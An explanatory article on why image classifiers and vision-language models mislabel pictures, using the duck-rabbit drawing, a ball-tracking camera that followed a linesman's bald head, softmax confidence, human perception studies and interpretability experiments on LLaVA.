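# Misclassification of images by machine-learning systems: the duck-rabbit, the linesman's bald head and what such errors reveal

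## How a vision system arrives at a label

Image recognition is the branch of machine learning that deals with programs that identify what a picture shows. Photo libraries, driver-assistance systems and automatic cameras depend on it. These programs' errors often differ from human ones. For example, a system may name an object correctly, then give it an entirely different name when the picture is rotated slightly or the object's surroundings change.

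In March 2019 Janelle Shane, a research scientist in optics, gave Google's commercial image-recognition service the duck-rabbit, a line drawing in which the bill of a duck doubles as the ears of a rabbit. The service labelled the drawing "rabbit" at one angle and "duck" at another. Max Woolf, a data scientist at BuzzFeed, then tried a series of angles and found that the label depended on the orientation, as the technology site Packt Hub (2019) reported.

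In October 2020 the Scottish football club Inverness Caledonian Thistle streamed a home match against Ayr United through a camera that follows the ball automatically. STV News reported that the camera at times followed the linesman's bald head instead, and that supporters watching at home missed some of the action (*Camera confuses linesman's bald head for ball during match*, 2020).

### From pixels to scores

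To a computer, an image is a grid of numbers. A colour photograph of 800 by 600 pixels consists of 1,440,000 numbers between 0 and 255, because each pixel needs one for red, one for green and one for blue. This example comes from Stanford CS231n's lecture slides *Image Classification* (2025), which also point out the difficulty that all the pixels change when the camera moves, even though the cat in front of it is still a cat. A recognition system therefore has to compute something from the pixels that stays fairly steady despite such changes but differs between cats and dogs.

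The simplest method is a linear classifier. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant to get the score for one label. It repeats this for each label with a different set of weights. The Stanford slides use a toy image of four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the constant is 1.1, so the cat score is 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4.0 + 1.1 = −96.8. The weights for "dog" give a much higher score, 437.9.

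Each weight here applies to a fixed position in the picture. This is a serious weakness, because if a cat moves to the left, different weights apply to it. Neural networks do better by stacking many layers of weighted sums with a simple non-linear step between them, often one that replaces every negative value with zero. Without that step, the whole stack would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

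In a convolutional network, a common design for images, the first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. A filter produces a high value wherever the patch beneath it matches its pattern, such as an edge between light and dark. The next layer slides its own filters over these results, so it can respond to combinations of edges, and later layers repeat the process. Komorowski, Kurzejamski and Sarwas (2019), in *DeepBall*, describe a small network of this type that finds the ball in football footage. Its first block starts with eight filters of 7 by 7 pixels. By the third block it has 32 maps of the scene, each only 67 by 120 cells for a high-definition frame. The later layers lose the exact positions that the early ones preserve, but each of their cells draws on a larger part of the picture, including more of what surrounds an object.

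A feature is any property of the image that affects the model's output, such as a colour, an outline, a texture or a background. The designers of a network choose how many filters it has and how large they are. Training sets the weights inside the filters, so nobody picks the features by hand, and a feature may not match anything people have a word for. The last layer of a typical classifier works much like the linear classifier above, but on features instead of raw pixels. It computes a weighted sum of the features for each label, and that sum is the label's score.

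### Softmax and the decision boundary

Raw scores can be negative and they add up to nothing in particular. Most classifiers that must pick one label convert them with the softmax function, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives in this form, where *s* stands for a raw score and *p* for the converted one:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to 1. Neither step changes the order of the scores, so the label with the highest raw score also has the highest converted score.

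A classifier with only two labels might score a picture 2.0 for duck and 1.8 for rabbit. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39 and 6.05, and dividing each by their sum, 13.44, gives about 55% duck and 45% rabbit. If a small change to the picture raises the rabbit score by 0.5, to 2.3, its exponential becomes 9.97, the sum becomes 17.36, and the result is about 43% duck and 57% rabbit. The top label changes from duck to rabbit even though the duck score stays the same.

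The decision boundary between two labels is the set of images for which they tie for the highest score. In the example the tie comes when the rabbit score reaches 2.0, so a rise of just over 0.2 would have been enough. Compare a picture that scores 6.0 for duck and 1.0 for rabbit. It starts at 99.3% duck, and the same rise of 0.5 in the rabbit score brings it down to 98.9%. How close an image lies to the boundary therefore matters as much as the size of the change. (The size is also hard to judge by eye, because a turn of a few degrees looks slight to a person and can still alter a large share of the pixel values.)

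Softmax probabilities vary smoothly, but the switch from duck to rabbit looks sudden to someone who sees only the most probable label. Someone who saw the probability of "duck" fall from 55% to 43% would probably consider the picture a close call both times. *Dive into Deep Learning* distinguishes "hard" assignments, which put an image in one category, from "soft" ones, which give a probability for each category, and notes that practitioners blur the two because they often use soft models to make hard choices.

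### What a confidence score measures

A course note from Seoul National University, adapted from the Stanford material, defines image classification as assigning an image one label from a fixed set of categories. The set must be fixed because the last layer needs separate weights for each label, and training can find those weights only for labels the builders supplied. Softmax then divides a total of 1 among the labels, whatever the picture shows. Given a photograph of a teapot, the duck-and-rabbit classifier returns a percentage for duck and a percentage for rabbit, and it can answer "neither" only if the builders have made that an option.

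The percentages also depend on how many labels are on the list. If the builders add a third label, "drawing", and the first picture above scores 2.0 for it, duck drops from 55% to 35% and rabbit from 45% to 29%, although the picture has not changed.

Some classifiers avoid this competition between labels by scoring each one separately, so that "duck", "pond" and "bird" can all score high for one photograph. Even these scores can measure different things. Google Cloud's documentation for its image service lists several quantities, each running from 0 to 1, including the confidence that a thing is present in the image and the relevance of the label to the image. A picture of the Eiffel Tower and a picture with a towering building in the distance may get the same confidence for "tower", but the label is likely to be more relevant to the first.

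The confidence score is the number between 0 and 1 that a model attaches to a label. It would match the chance that the label is correct if, for example, 80% of labels with a score of 0.8 were correct. The softmax formula doesn't guarantee this. Multiplying every raw score by ten turns 2.0 and 1.8 into 20 and 18, which raises the confidence score for "duck" from 0.55 to 0.88. The order of the scores stays the same for every image, so the classifier makes the same mistakes with higher confidence scores.

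The Stanford slides give an example of a confident error, in which a picture of a cat gets a raw score of 3.2 for "cat", 5.1 for one wrong label and −1.7 for another. Softmax turns the first two scores into probabilities of 0.13 for "cat" and 0.87 for the wrong label. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes softmax outputs as *estimated* probabilities. The estimates are based on the training images and are only as good as the resemblance between those images and the picture being classified.

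### Classifiers, detectors and vision-language models

People use the term "image recognition" loosely for systems with different inputs and outputs. A classifier takes an image and returns one or more labels for the whole image. It doesn't say where anything is, so the label "duck" may refer to something in the corner.

A detector reports where in an image an object of a given kind is, with a confidence for each location. The network that Komorowski and colleagues built takes a single video frame and produces a map of 268 by 480 locations, 128,640 in all. At each location it still chooses from a fixed list of labels, here only "ball" and "background", and a softmax divides the total confidence between them. The program then finds the location with the highest ball confidence. If that value reaches a threshold, the program returns the location as the position of the ball; otherwise it reports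 no ball. Komorowski and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy on a validation set. A lower threshold finds more of the balls that are hard to see, but also reports more balls where there are none.

A vision-language model takes an image together with text. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images* (Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch, 2024) divides these models into two types. One type, the contrastive model, scores how well an image and a piece of text match. OpenAI's CLIP is the standard example. Contrastive models are trained to place images and text in a shared mathematical space, where a picture lies close to its caption and far from text that doesn't match it. To classify an image, the user writes the candidate labels as text and takes the one that matches best. The user can change the labels without retraining the model, but the model can choose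 only from the labels supplied.

Generative models answer in words and can produce a description that nobody listed beforehand. They consist of a language model and a module that translates visual information into a form the language model can process. Researchers can also use them to compare fixed options. Panagopoulou and colleagues supplied two interpretations of each picture and calculated the probability the model assigned to each as a continuation.

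### What training rewards

Training starts with images whose labels are known and with more or less arbitrary weights. For each image, the program computes a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the share that softmax gave to the correct label. In the Stanford cat example, the loss is −log 0.13, or 2.04. A ten-label classifier that has learned nothing gives each label a tenth, so its loss is about 2.3. The program then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this many times.

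The direction of the shift depends on the share that softmax gave each label, minus 1 if the label is correct. For a training picture of a duck that came out at 55% duck and 45% rabbit, this gives −0.45 for the duck score and +0.45 for the rabbit score, so lowering the loss means raising the duck score and reducing the rabbit score. The loss would reach zero only if the correct label's share were exactly 1, which would take an infinitely large gap between the scores. Training therefore keeps pushing the scores apart even after every training image has its correct label, which is one reason high confidence scores are so common.

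This calculation uses only the scores and the correct label, not the reason the label is correct. If most ducks in the training set are on water, features that respond to water lower the loss just as features that respond to bills do, so training strengthens both.

Developers test their models on labelled images kept out of training. This can show that a model has merely memorised its examples, but not that it relies on a misleading pattern present in both the training and test images. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a company that wanted to detect the roadside for self-driving cars and added synthetic scenes from a game engine to its training data. The detector did very well on test scenes from the same engine but failed badly in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture, and the detector had learned to recognise that texture. This is an example of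 a shortcut feature, which predicts the label in the training data without being part of what makes the label correct. The book does not name the company or cite a source, so the story is better used as an illustration than as evidence.

The move from rendered roads to real ones is a distribution shift, a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is used on. *Dive into Deep Learning* distinguishes several forms. In covariate shift, the images change but the rule connecting image to label stays the same. The roadside detector is one example. Another is a face detector that does well on every benchmark but fails on close-ups where the face fills the frame, because the training set had none. In label shift, the frequency of the categories changes, as when a classifier trained on 1,000 pictures of each of 1,000 categories is used where some categories are common and others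 rare. In concept shift, the meaning of the labels changes.

Statistical corrections exist for the first two forms. The usual correction for covariate shift is to weight each training image by its probability in actual use divided by its probability in the training data, so that images more typical of actual use count for more. If a kind of image never occurs in the training data, the division is by zero, and no reweighting of the existing images can make up for the missing ones.

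## Ambiguity and error: the duck-rabbit drawing given to an image classifier

The drawing that Janelle Shane gave to Google's service is a bistable image, meaning that it supports two incompatible interpretations and people usually see one at a time. It is an odd test for a classifier because nobody can look up the right answer. But psychologists have been showing the drawing to people for over a century, so the service's labels can be compared with recorded human answers.

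### From a magazine riddle to "seeing as"

The drawing first appeared in the German humour magazine *Fliegende Blätter* on 23 October 1892. Its caption was a riddle, "Which animals are most like each other?", with the answer "Rabbit and Duck" underneath. *Harper's Weekly* printed a version in the United States less than four weeks later. According to MathWorld's *Rabbit-Duck Illusion*, the American psychologist Joseph Jastrow based his version on that one.

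Jastrow discussed the figure in "The Mind's Eye", an article in the January 1899 issue of Popular Science Monthly. He argued that perception depends on mental activity as well as on the stimulus, using the figure alongside drawings such as the Necker cube, a wire-frame cube that seems to jump between two positions in depth. He called seeing "very considerably a subjective matter depending upon the eye that sees", a line quoted in the Psychonomic Society's *When too much inhibition freezes ducks and bunnies into their perceptual place*.

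The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein made the drawing famous outside psychology. He drew a simpler version for a draft addendum to his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) to clarify what it is to notice an aspect of something. His first example was a person who looks at a face, suddenly notices its likeness to another, and sees it differently while also seeing that it has not changed. Artefacts of Writing's *Wittgenstein's duck-rabbit.2* (2021) explains that he had to add a distinction for the duck-rabbit, between the "continuous seeing" of an aspect and its "lighting up". A person who has only seen a rabbit in the drawing is seeing one aspect continuously. When that person suddenly sees the duck, a new aspect lights up. Philosophers discuss both under the heading of "seeing as".

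*Three Kinds of Nonconceptual Seeing-as*, a 2017 philosophy paper, describes seeing-as in a way that resembles how a classifier works. It treats perceptions as marks in a space where similar things lie close together, and hypothesizes that the duck-rabbit is so schematic that people have some choice about where to put its mark. On this view, seeing the drawing as a duck is just placing its mark nearer to the marks for ducks. A classifier also gives each image a position, based on its features' values, and the label depends on which side of the decision boundary that position lies on.

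An ordinary classifier, however, does not choose between the two readings. Given the same pixels and weights, it computes the same scores every time. A person can stare at an unchanging drawing and see the rabbit become a duck, but Google's service gave its second label only after Shane had turned the drawing, which changed the grid of pixels. This differs from the "lighting up" that Wittgenstein described and is closer to experiments in which people see the drawing at different angles.

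### What people see, and what changes their answers

Most people today say "duck" when asked about the drawing in its usual position. Wiseman and Watt showed it to 300 people recruited online for *Do ambiguous images provide psychological insights?* (2025), told them that it could be viewed in different ways, and asked what they had seen first. Of the 300, 213 said a duck, 85 said a rabbit and 2 said "neither or something else".

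They mainly wanted to test the popular claim that the answer reveals something about personality. People who saw the rabbit first scored slightly higher for optimism, 4.65 against 4.20 on a seven-point scale, but Wiseman and Watt call the effects very small and doubt that they matter in everyday life. Results for other personal characteristics are mixed. In a 1953 BBC project, to which nearly 4,000 people replied by postcard, men were more likely than women to see a duck, older people were more likely to see a rabbit, and handedness made no difference. Wiseman and Watt, however, found no relation with age (the correlation was 0.003).

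The time of year seems to matter more. In a study published in 1993, Peter and Susanne Brugger showed the drawing to children and adults in Switzerland, either around Easter or in October. Those tested around Easter tended to see a rabbit, and those tested in October a duck. The usual explanation is that the Easter bunny had primed the first group. In a similar study, Australians were more likely than Americans to see a kangaroo in a figure that can also look like a whale.

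These studies all measure what people report, which can change without any change in what they see. This problem is most serious in experiments with rewards. In one, which Wiseman and Watt also summarise, participants earned a reward for spotting either farm animals or sea creatures, and their answers to a horse-or-seal figure matched the rewarded category. But a 2026 paper's title states its conclusion, *Motivation biases behavior but not perception*. The Easter result is open to the same doubt, since someone with bunnies in mind may just think of the word "rabbit" sooner.

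The most useful experiment for comparison with Google's service tested orientation. In *How does the mind handle uncertainty in ambiguous figures?*, Moreno Sánchez, Aznar Casanova and Torro Alves (2016) briefly showed observers 17 rotations of an ambiguous figure and asked for a quick response to each. Observers assigned each rotation to a category with a probability that depended on how close the figure came to a typical example of that category. Their answers therefore became gradually more or less certain as the figure turned, rather than switching at a fixed angle. When the information in the picture was poor or confusing, the observer and the context influenced the answer more than the figure's physical properties did. That would help to explain how even the date could affect the result.

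Which animal people see is also related to where they look. Hsu and Chen (2025), in *Eye-movement patterns for perceiving bistable figures*, recorded eye movements while observers watched the duck-rabbit and the Necker cube and reported each reversal. Observers looked at different regions depending on which interpretation they saw, and their gaze shifted before the reversal, which suggests that the eye movement was not merely a result of seeing the other animal. In another experiment, the tendency to see a figure as facing into the frame around it affected which animal observers saw first, but the effect faded as they kept looking. When Hsu and Chen masked the region an observer was attending to, so that it stood out less, both gaze shifts and reversals became more frequent.

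Controlling where people look tests the effect of fixation more directly, but the result for the duck-rabbit is weak. *Motivation biases behavior but not perception* reports an experiment in which 24 participants had to fixate on a region that was diagnostic of one interpretation. Across four bistable figures, what they saw followed where they had to look. For the duck-rabbit alone, the effect was just significant (p = 0.036), with a Bayes factor of 1.68, meaning the data were only 1.68 times as likely if fixation has an effect as if it has none. The Bayes factor for the well-known drawing of a young and an old woman was 32. Fixation probably influences what people see in the duck-rabbit, but most of the evidence comes from Hsu and Chen's recordings and their masking experiment.

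Words can also affect how people see the drawing. Willis (2018), in *Research on optical illusion gives insight into how we perceive the world*, describes work by the neuroscientist Kyle Mathewson, who placed two copies of the drawing side by side. About half of people cannot at first see one copy as a duck and the other as a rabbit. Suggesting that they imagine a duck eating a rabbit helps them do so.

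### The tests of March 2019

Shane posted the result from Google Cloud Vision on 6 March 2019, and Max Woolf posted the follow-up a day later. The service uses models that Google has already trained to sort images into thousands of categories, so neither Shane nor Woolf had taught it anything about ducks or rabbits. Woolf wrote a Python program that rotated the drawing and requested a prediction for each rotation, then turned the results into an animation. Woolf also published the code and a file of the predictions at every rotation, as Packt Hub reported.

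Developers often rotate training images at random and keep the labels the same, which teaches a model to give the same answer whichever way up an object is. Along with the animation, Woolf suggested that Google might have done less of this, or that the ducks and rabbits in the training images might have had typical orientations. In photographs, a rabbit's ears usually point upwards and a duck's bill usually points sideways. If the training images follow that pattern, a long shape is evidence for "rabbit" when it points upwards and for "duck" when it lies on its side. Random rotation would weaken the pattern, because the training images would then include rabbits with their ears pointing in every direction.

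Woolf offered this as a conjecture, using the phrases "I suppose" and "there may be". The labels the service returns cannot show how Google prepared its training images. But the conjecture predicts that unambiguous photographs of real rabbits and ducks should also be harder for the service to label when rotated.

More rotation in training would not necessarily have produced a better answer to the duck-rabbit, either. A classifier with perfect invariance to rotation would return one label for the drawing at every angle. It would be more consistent than the service that Woolf tested, but less like the observers in the experiment by Moreno Sánchez and colleagues, whose answers did depend on the angle. (Some vision-language models are sensitive to it too: Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, found that a slight rotation is enough to reverse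 their preferred interpretation.)

### Was the changed label a mistake?

Reactions on the discussion site Reddit were divided. Some users agreed with Woolf that the model might have an orientation bias, and one thought the result showed how poorly many neural networks handle ambiguity. Others replied that the model had done nothing wrong. Their argument, set out in steps, goes like this:

- A misclassification requires a correct label that the classifier failed to give.
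- The duck-rabbit has no single correct label.
- So the change from "rabbit" to "duck" was not a misclassification.

The requirement of a correct label is slightly too strict, because "teapot" would be a wrong label for the duck-rabbit even though no single label is right. An error requires only that some labels are acceptable and that the classifier gives one that isn't. The argument still holds under this weaker requirement, provided that "duck" and "rabbit" are each acceptable at the angles where the service gave them.

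The claim that there is no single correct label is harder to assess, because rotating the drawing produces many different images. For the drawing in its usual position, the claim looks sound. The original caption names both animals, and Wiseman and Watt's participants split 213 to 85 in favour of the duck, so a classifier that answered "rabbit" would agree with more than a quarter of them. But people's answers depend on how closely a rotated figure resembles a typical duck or a typical rabbit. There may be angles at which almost everyone says "rabbit", and a classifier that answered "duck" there would be making something very like an ordinary mistake. Deciding whether Google's service did so would require comparing its labels with people's answers at each angle Woolf used. The critics are right that a change of label is not in itself an error, but without that comparison they haven't shown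 that every label in the series was acceptable.

Getting "rabbit" at one angle and "duck" at another doesn't establish that the service could "see both", an ability one of the critics called a strength. The service may have given the other animal a negligible score each time. Evidence that it had registered both would be substantial scores for both labels on the same image. A reader can't infer this from the top label alone, since it is the same for a close call as for a clear preference. The complaint that neural networks handle ambiguity poorly needs the same evidence, because poor handling would mean a high score for one animal where people are divided.

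The test is useful even if neither label counts as an error. Rotation fills in the corners and slightly blurs the image, but otherwise leaves the lines and the distances between them unchanged. If the label changes, the scores must depend on features that are sensitive to orientation. The angle at which it changes shows where the rotated drawing crosses the decision boundary, and can be compared with the angle at which people are evenly divided. Suppose, hypothetically, that people split evenly at 10 degrees and a classifier changes its label at 60. Between those angles, the classifier would give the label that most people reject.

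### Disagreement as a measure of ambiguity

So far "ambiguous" has meant little more than "open to two interpretations", and some philosophers object to the word even in that sense. McGinn argues in *Understanding the Duck-Rabbit* that it is at best a misleading metaphor. A word like "bank" is ambiguous because it has two meanings, but a drawing is not a linguistic act, and there is no question of what it was intended to mean. McGinn also finds Wittgenstein's phrase "noticing an aspect" too broad, since people notice aspects of things all the time, such as the shape of someone's nose, without seeing one thing turn into another.

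For judging classifiers, an image's ambiguity can be defined as the extent to which a given group of people disagree about which of a given set of labels fits it. This definition avoids the question of meaning. Psychologists used this approach long before anyone applied it to machine learning. In the 1960s G. H. Fisher drew series of figures that changed step by step, showed each one separately, and scored which of two interpretations people gave, to find the most evenly balanced figure.

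A common way to turn disagreement into a number is entropy. If *q* is the share of people who choose a label, the entropy of their answers in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i$$

The entropy of people's labels for an image is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 bit when people divide evenly between two labels. Wiseman and Watt's participants, excluding the two who answered "neither", chose duck 71.5% of the time and rabbit 28.5%, which gives 0.86 bits. If 49 out of 50 people called a photograph a cat and one called it a dog, the entropy would be 0.14 bits.

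The same shares can be used to test a classifier's confidence scores, by averaging the logarithmic loss used in training over all 298 answers and treating each person's answer as correct in turn. A classifier that gives the drawing 0.99 for duck and 0.01 for rabbit has an average loss of 1.32. One that gives each animal 0.5 does much better, at 0.69, and one whose scores match the human shares has the lowest possible loss, 0.60. But if classifiers are judged only on agreement with the majority, the one that gives 0.99 for duck is scored as fully correct. A single forced label hides ambiguity because it discards the answers of the 85 people who saw a rabbit, which are evidence that such a high score was unjustified.

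The result depends on the labels people can choose from. *Rapid detection of social interactions is the result of domain general attentional processes* used a version of the duck-rabbit after an informal check with people who had not seen the figure before. They always saw the rabbit, but the other animal reminded them more of a seagull than a duck, and the researchers then described the figure to participants as "rabbit or seagull". A choice between "duck" and "rabbit" would have concealed this. If those were the only permitted answers, a classifier that labelled this version "gull" would look wrong, even though its answer would be reasonable given what people said unprompted.

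Ordinary photographs produce disagreement too. CIFAR-10 is a widely used collection of photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten categories such as cat, dog, ship and frog. Joshua Peterson and colleagues, in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), collected about 50 human judgments for each of the collection's 10,000 test images and released them as CIFAR-10H. People agreed about most of the images but were divided over some, often because so few pixels showed too little detail. The researchers then trained networks to predict the share of people who chose each category instead of a single label, so training no longer rewarded extreme confidence about images that divided people. The resulting networks performed better on images from outside the original collection.

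Larger photographs often contain several objects, but ImageNet, for years the standard test of image classifiers, gives each picture only one label out of 1,000. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Lucas Beyer and colleagues had models propose candidate labels for the pictures in its validation set and asked human annotators which of them fitted. A picture labelled "desk" might also show a keyboard and a screen, and a classifier that answers "keyboard" has made no mistake. Some categories, such as "laptop" and "notebook", also overlap so much that the choice between them is arbitrary. Beyer and colleagues found that the strongest models of the time predicted the new human judgments better than the original labels did, and that some of the models' apparent errors were errors in those labels.

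People disagree about labels for several reasons, and only some of these cases resemble the duck-rabbit. When a photograph shows both a desk and a keyboard, two annotators who name different objects are both right and would probably admit it. Annotators can also make careless mistakes or be unable to tell two breeds of dog apart, and then a larger group may agree on the wrong answer. With a photograph, knowing what was in front of the camera would usually settle the question. If half of the annotators take a blurred cat for a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" has still made an error, though one that many people share. The duck-rabbit was not drawn from a real animal, so apart from the caption of 1892, a label can be checked only against what people see.

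## How vision-language models choose between duck and rabbit

The label that Google's service returned at each angle doesn't show whether the other animal also had a substantial score. Researchers can check this in a vision-language model with public weights, because they can read the probability of every possible next word. They can also alter the numbers inside the model to find out what the answer depends on.

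### A first test with 29 images

Panagopoulou and colleagues tested twelve models from six families on 29 bistable images. These included several versions of the duck-rabbit, the Necker cube and Rubin's vase, whose outline doubles as two faces in profile. They varied each image's brightness, tinted it in six colours and rotated it in steps of 10 degrees. For each variant, they compared the probabilities each model gave to the two supplied interpretations.

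Most models clearly preferred one interpretation, and for the duck-rabbit it was usually the duck. Rotating the image affected these preferences much more than changing its brightness or tint, which had little effect except in CLIP and one or two other models. This small effect is unsurprising where the outline remained visible, but the strongest settings reduced the picture to a single colour, and most models still had similar preferences. Those preferences must have come from something other than the drawing. Panagopoulou and colleagues attribute them to the language model, which has learned from text that some words are more likely than others. In support of this explanation, versions of BLIP-2 that were trained on the same images and captions but contained different language models had almost opposite preferences for some pictures.

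The researchers also tried seven prompts and replaced the labels with synonyms. They conclude that wording matters more than changes to the image, but different prompts made little difference when averaged over the models. Individual models, especially two versions of CLIP, varied a lot. Most synonyms had mild effects. The main exception was "panhandler", which replaced "beggar" as a label for a drawing that shows either a grimacing face or a beggar. The change moved the models strongly towards the face, probably because "panhandler" is a rare word. This is a weakness of the method as well as a finding about the models, since the probability of a label depends partly on how common the word is.

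The models often disagreed with people, but for most of the images the human answers came from only three annotators, all students at one American institution. The researchers could use a larger study only for Rubin's vase, where 70 participants had viewed eight versions. People tended to see the vase in two versions where the faces merge into a continuous background, but the models did not. For the duck-rabbit, the models preferred the duck, like most of Wiseman and Watt's participants.

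### Rotation, a red circle and "It's Easter"

Takatsuki and colleagues focused on the duck-rabbit and asked whether what changes people's answers also changes a model's. They tested nine open models. Five belong to the LLaVA family, which connects CLIP's image encoder to a language model, and four have other designs. They gave each model the *Harper's Weekly* version of the drawing, an instruction to list every animal in the image, and the beginning of an answer, "I see a".

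A language model continues a text by giving a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The probabilities of tokens such as "bird" and "rabb" therefore show how strongly the model favours each animal before it names either. Takatsuki and colleagues rotated the drawing one degree at a time and recorded these probabilities. All five LLaVA models favoured the duck when the drawing was in its usual position. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model they studied most closely, turning the drawing a few degrees made the rabbit more probable. The upright drawing therefore lies close to this model's decision boundary, which the answer "duck" alone does not show. The angle and sharpness of the reversal differed between models.

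The next test imitated a shift of gaze. Takatsuki and colleagues resized the drawing to 336 by 336 pixels and drew a red circle on it, 48 pixels across. They moved the circle across a grid and ran the model again at each position. Rabbit words became more probable when the circle was near the rabbit's mouth, and duck words became more probable when it was near the duck's beak. The resulting map resembles the one that Hsu and Chen obtained from people's eye movements, though the comparison is only visual, with no statistic. All five LLaVA models gave similar maps, but they share an image encoder, so these aren't five independent confirmations. Of the other four models, two shifted towards the rabbit when the circle was near its mouth, and two gave maps that matched the human one less clearly.

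Verbal cues also influenced the answer. Adding "It starts with 'r'." to the question strongly favoured the rabbit. Cues about meaning, such as "It's terrestrial.", had weaker effects that varied between models. "It's Easter." favoured the rabbit, as the season seemed to do in the Bruggers' study, but saying that it was *not* Easter did not push the answer towards the duck. Some other negated cues, such as "not avian", often had the opposite effect to their positive versions, so the models did not simply ignore "not".

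To test whether a cue makes a model produce the suggested word whatever the picture shows, Takatsuki and colleagues gave the same cues with pictures of only the other animal. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the letter cues raised the probability of the suggested animal to between 0.23 and 0.43 for ambiguous pictures, but only to between 0.03 and 0.05 for pictures of the other animal. The cues therefore rarely produced "duck" without something duck-like in the picture, but they could still cause other errors. When the picture showed a rabbit and the cue was the letter "d", probability moved to "deer", "dog" and "donkey".

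### Fifty new duck-rabbits

Results from one famous drawing may not hold for others, and that drawing may have been in a model's training data. Takatsuki and colleagues therefore made new images with a technique from *Visual Anagrams* (Geng, Park and Owens, 2023). A visual anagram is an image that shows something else when its pixels are rearranged, for example by a quarter turn.

The technique uses a diffusion model, an image generator that starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step. At every step the generator estimates which part of the current picture is noise, given a text description of the picture it should produce. Geng and colleagues have it make two estimates, one for the picture as it stands and one for a rotated copy with a different description. They turn the second estimate back and take the average:

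$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\epsilon(x, \text{duck}) + R^{-1}\epsilon(Rx, \text{rabbit})\right]$$

Here *x* is the noisy picture, *ε* the estimated noise, *R* the quarter turn and *R*⁻¹ the turn back. Removing the average moves the picture towards a duck in one orientation and a rabbit in the other. A quarter turn is suitable because it only rearranges pixels, so the rotated noise keeps the statistical properties that the generator learned to handle.

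People also respond differently to such images depending on which object they see. Neuroscience News' *AI Images That Change When Rotated Reveal How the Mind Sees* describes experiments in which Tal Boger and Chaz Firestone of Johns Hopkins University showed people an anagram that looks like a bear one way up and a butterfly the other. When asked to adjust the picture to the size they liked best, participants made the bear larger than the butterfly, although the pixels were identical.

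Takatsuki and colleagues generated 100 candidate images and had another model, GPT-5-nano, name the animal five times in each of the two orientations. They kept the 50 images that it called a duck or similar bird at least four times out of five in one orientation and a rabbit at least four times out of five in the other. No people took part in this selection, so it is unknown how evenly people would divide over the images at the angles in between.

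For each image and model, the researchers then fitted a curve to the share of probability that went to the duck word, out of the total for both animals:

$$p_{\text{duck}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-k(\theta - \theta_0))}$$

Here *θ* is the angle of rotation, *k* sets how steep the change is, and *θ*₀ is the angle at which the image crosses the model's decision boundary. Depending on the model, 37 to 44 of the 50 images gave a usable curve, with the preference reversing at some angle. The researchers left the rest out of the analyses that depend on the boundary, so those averages cover only images that reversed clearly. The change in preference resembled the gradual one that Moreno Sánchez and colleagues found in people.

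The control used matching pictures of a duck and a rabbit side by side, rotated through the same range. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored the duck word higher than the rabbit word throughout, so rotation alone does not make this model switch from one animal to the other.

### One animal or both

The researchers also used the side-by-side pictures to test whether models name both animals. The probability of the next token can't show this, because an answer that starts with "duck" may go on to mention a rabbit. They therefore used beam search, which extends several probable continuations in parallel, and kept eight. GPT-5-nano sorted these by the animals they named, and the researchers added up the probabilities in each group.

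For the ambiguous images, LLaVA-1.5-7B put only about 10% of the probability on answers naming several animals at angles near the decision boundary, and less at other angles. It put at least 98% on such answers for the side-by-side pictures. The model could follow the instruction to list every animal, but it usually named just one when both interpretations shared the same lines. When the researchers started the answer with the animal the model had favoured less, the model was still more likely to end the sentence there than to add the other animal.

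In some models, a prompt weakened this preference for one animal. Telling the models "There are two animals." raised the share for several animals to between 37% and 56% in the two LLaVA-1.5 models and to between 13% and 19% in several others. Three models hardly changed.

A model may name only one animal because it treats the drawing as one object with two possible identities. Asked how many objects the image contained, the LLaVA models gave "1" a probability of 0.88 to 0.99 for the duck-rabbit, and "2" a probability of 0.87 to 0.99 for the side-by-side pictures. The models differed on another bistable picture, in which one area can be a raven and the area around it a bear. Three models gave "1" a probability of only 0.18 to 0.60 and put 43% to 51% of the probability on answers that named both animals. The other two gave "1" probabilities of 0.84 and 0.94 and named only one animal.

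People, like these models, tend to report one animal at a time, but only the reports are similar, because the models encode the picture just once. Takatsuki and colleagues point out that if a model gave a different answer when asked again, or because of random sampling, that would not be the same as a person's perceptual switch.

### Inside LLaVA-1.5-7B

LLaVA-1.5-7B divides the picture into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 square patches. CLIP's encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers. A connecting module passes these lists to the language model, which runs them through its 32 layers together with the question. The model then turns the final numbers at the last position into probabilities for the next token.

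Researchers can apply that last conversion earlier, to the numbers for a single patch at any layer. This technique, called the logit lens, gives the word that those numbers most resemble at that layer. Takatsuki and colleagues counted a patch as evidence for the bird or the rabbit if the animal's token reached a probability above 0.1 at some layer. The duck-rabbit contained patches of both kinds in different parts of the drawing, so the model had information about both animals from one unchanged picture.

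A word read off a patch might play no part in the answer, so the researchers replaced the numbers representing one animal's patches with zeros. The probability of naming that animal fell almost to nothing. This is better evidence that the patches matter, although the model would not normally encounter a patch of zeros. The researchers also traced which parts of the network added to each animal's score. Both scores rose sharply from about layer 20, largely through the mechanism that brings information from the patches to the position where the model computes the next word.

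Rotation and the red circle seem to act through these patches. As the drawing turned or the circle moved, the number of bird patches minus the number of rabbit patches broadly followed the difference between the final scores. This evidence is only correlational, unlike the evidence from removing patches.

The researchers expected verbal cues to work by a different route, through the model's queries. Each position in a language model computes a query, compares it with a key from every earlier position, and takes in more information from the positions that match well. A cue such as "It starts with 'r'." could change the queries so that the model draws more on the rabbit patches. To test this, the researchers took the queries from a run with an unhelpful cue, "It starts with 'x'.", and inserted them into a run with the helpful one. The swap removed only about 3% of the helpful cue's effect,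 but it should have removed most of it if the cue worked by redirecting the model to other patches.

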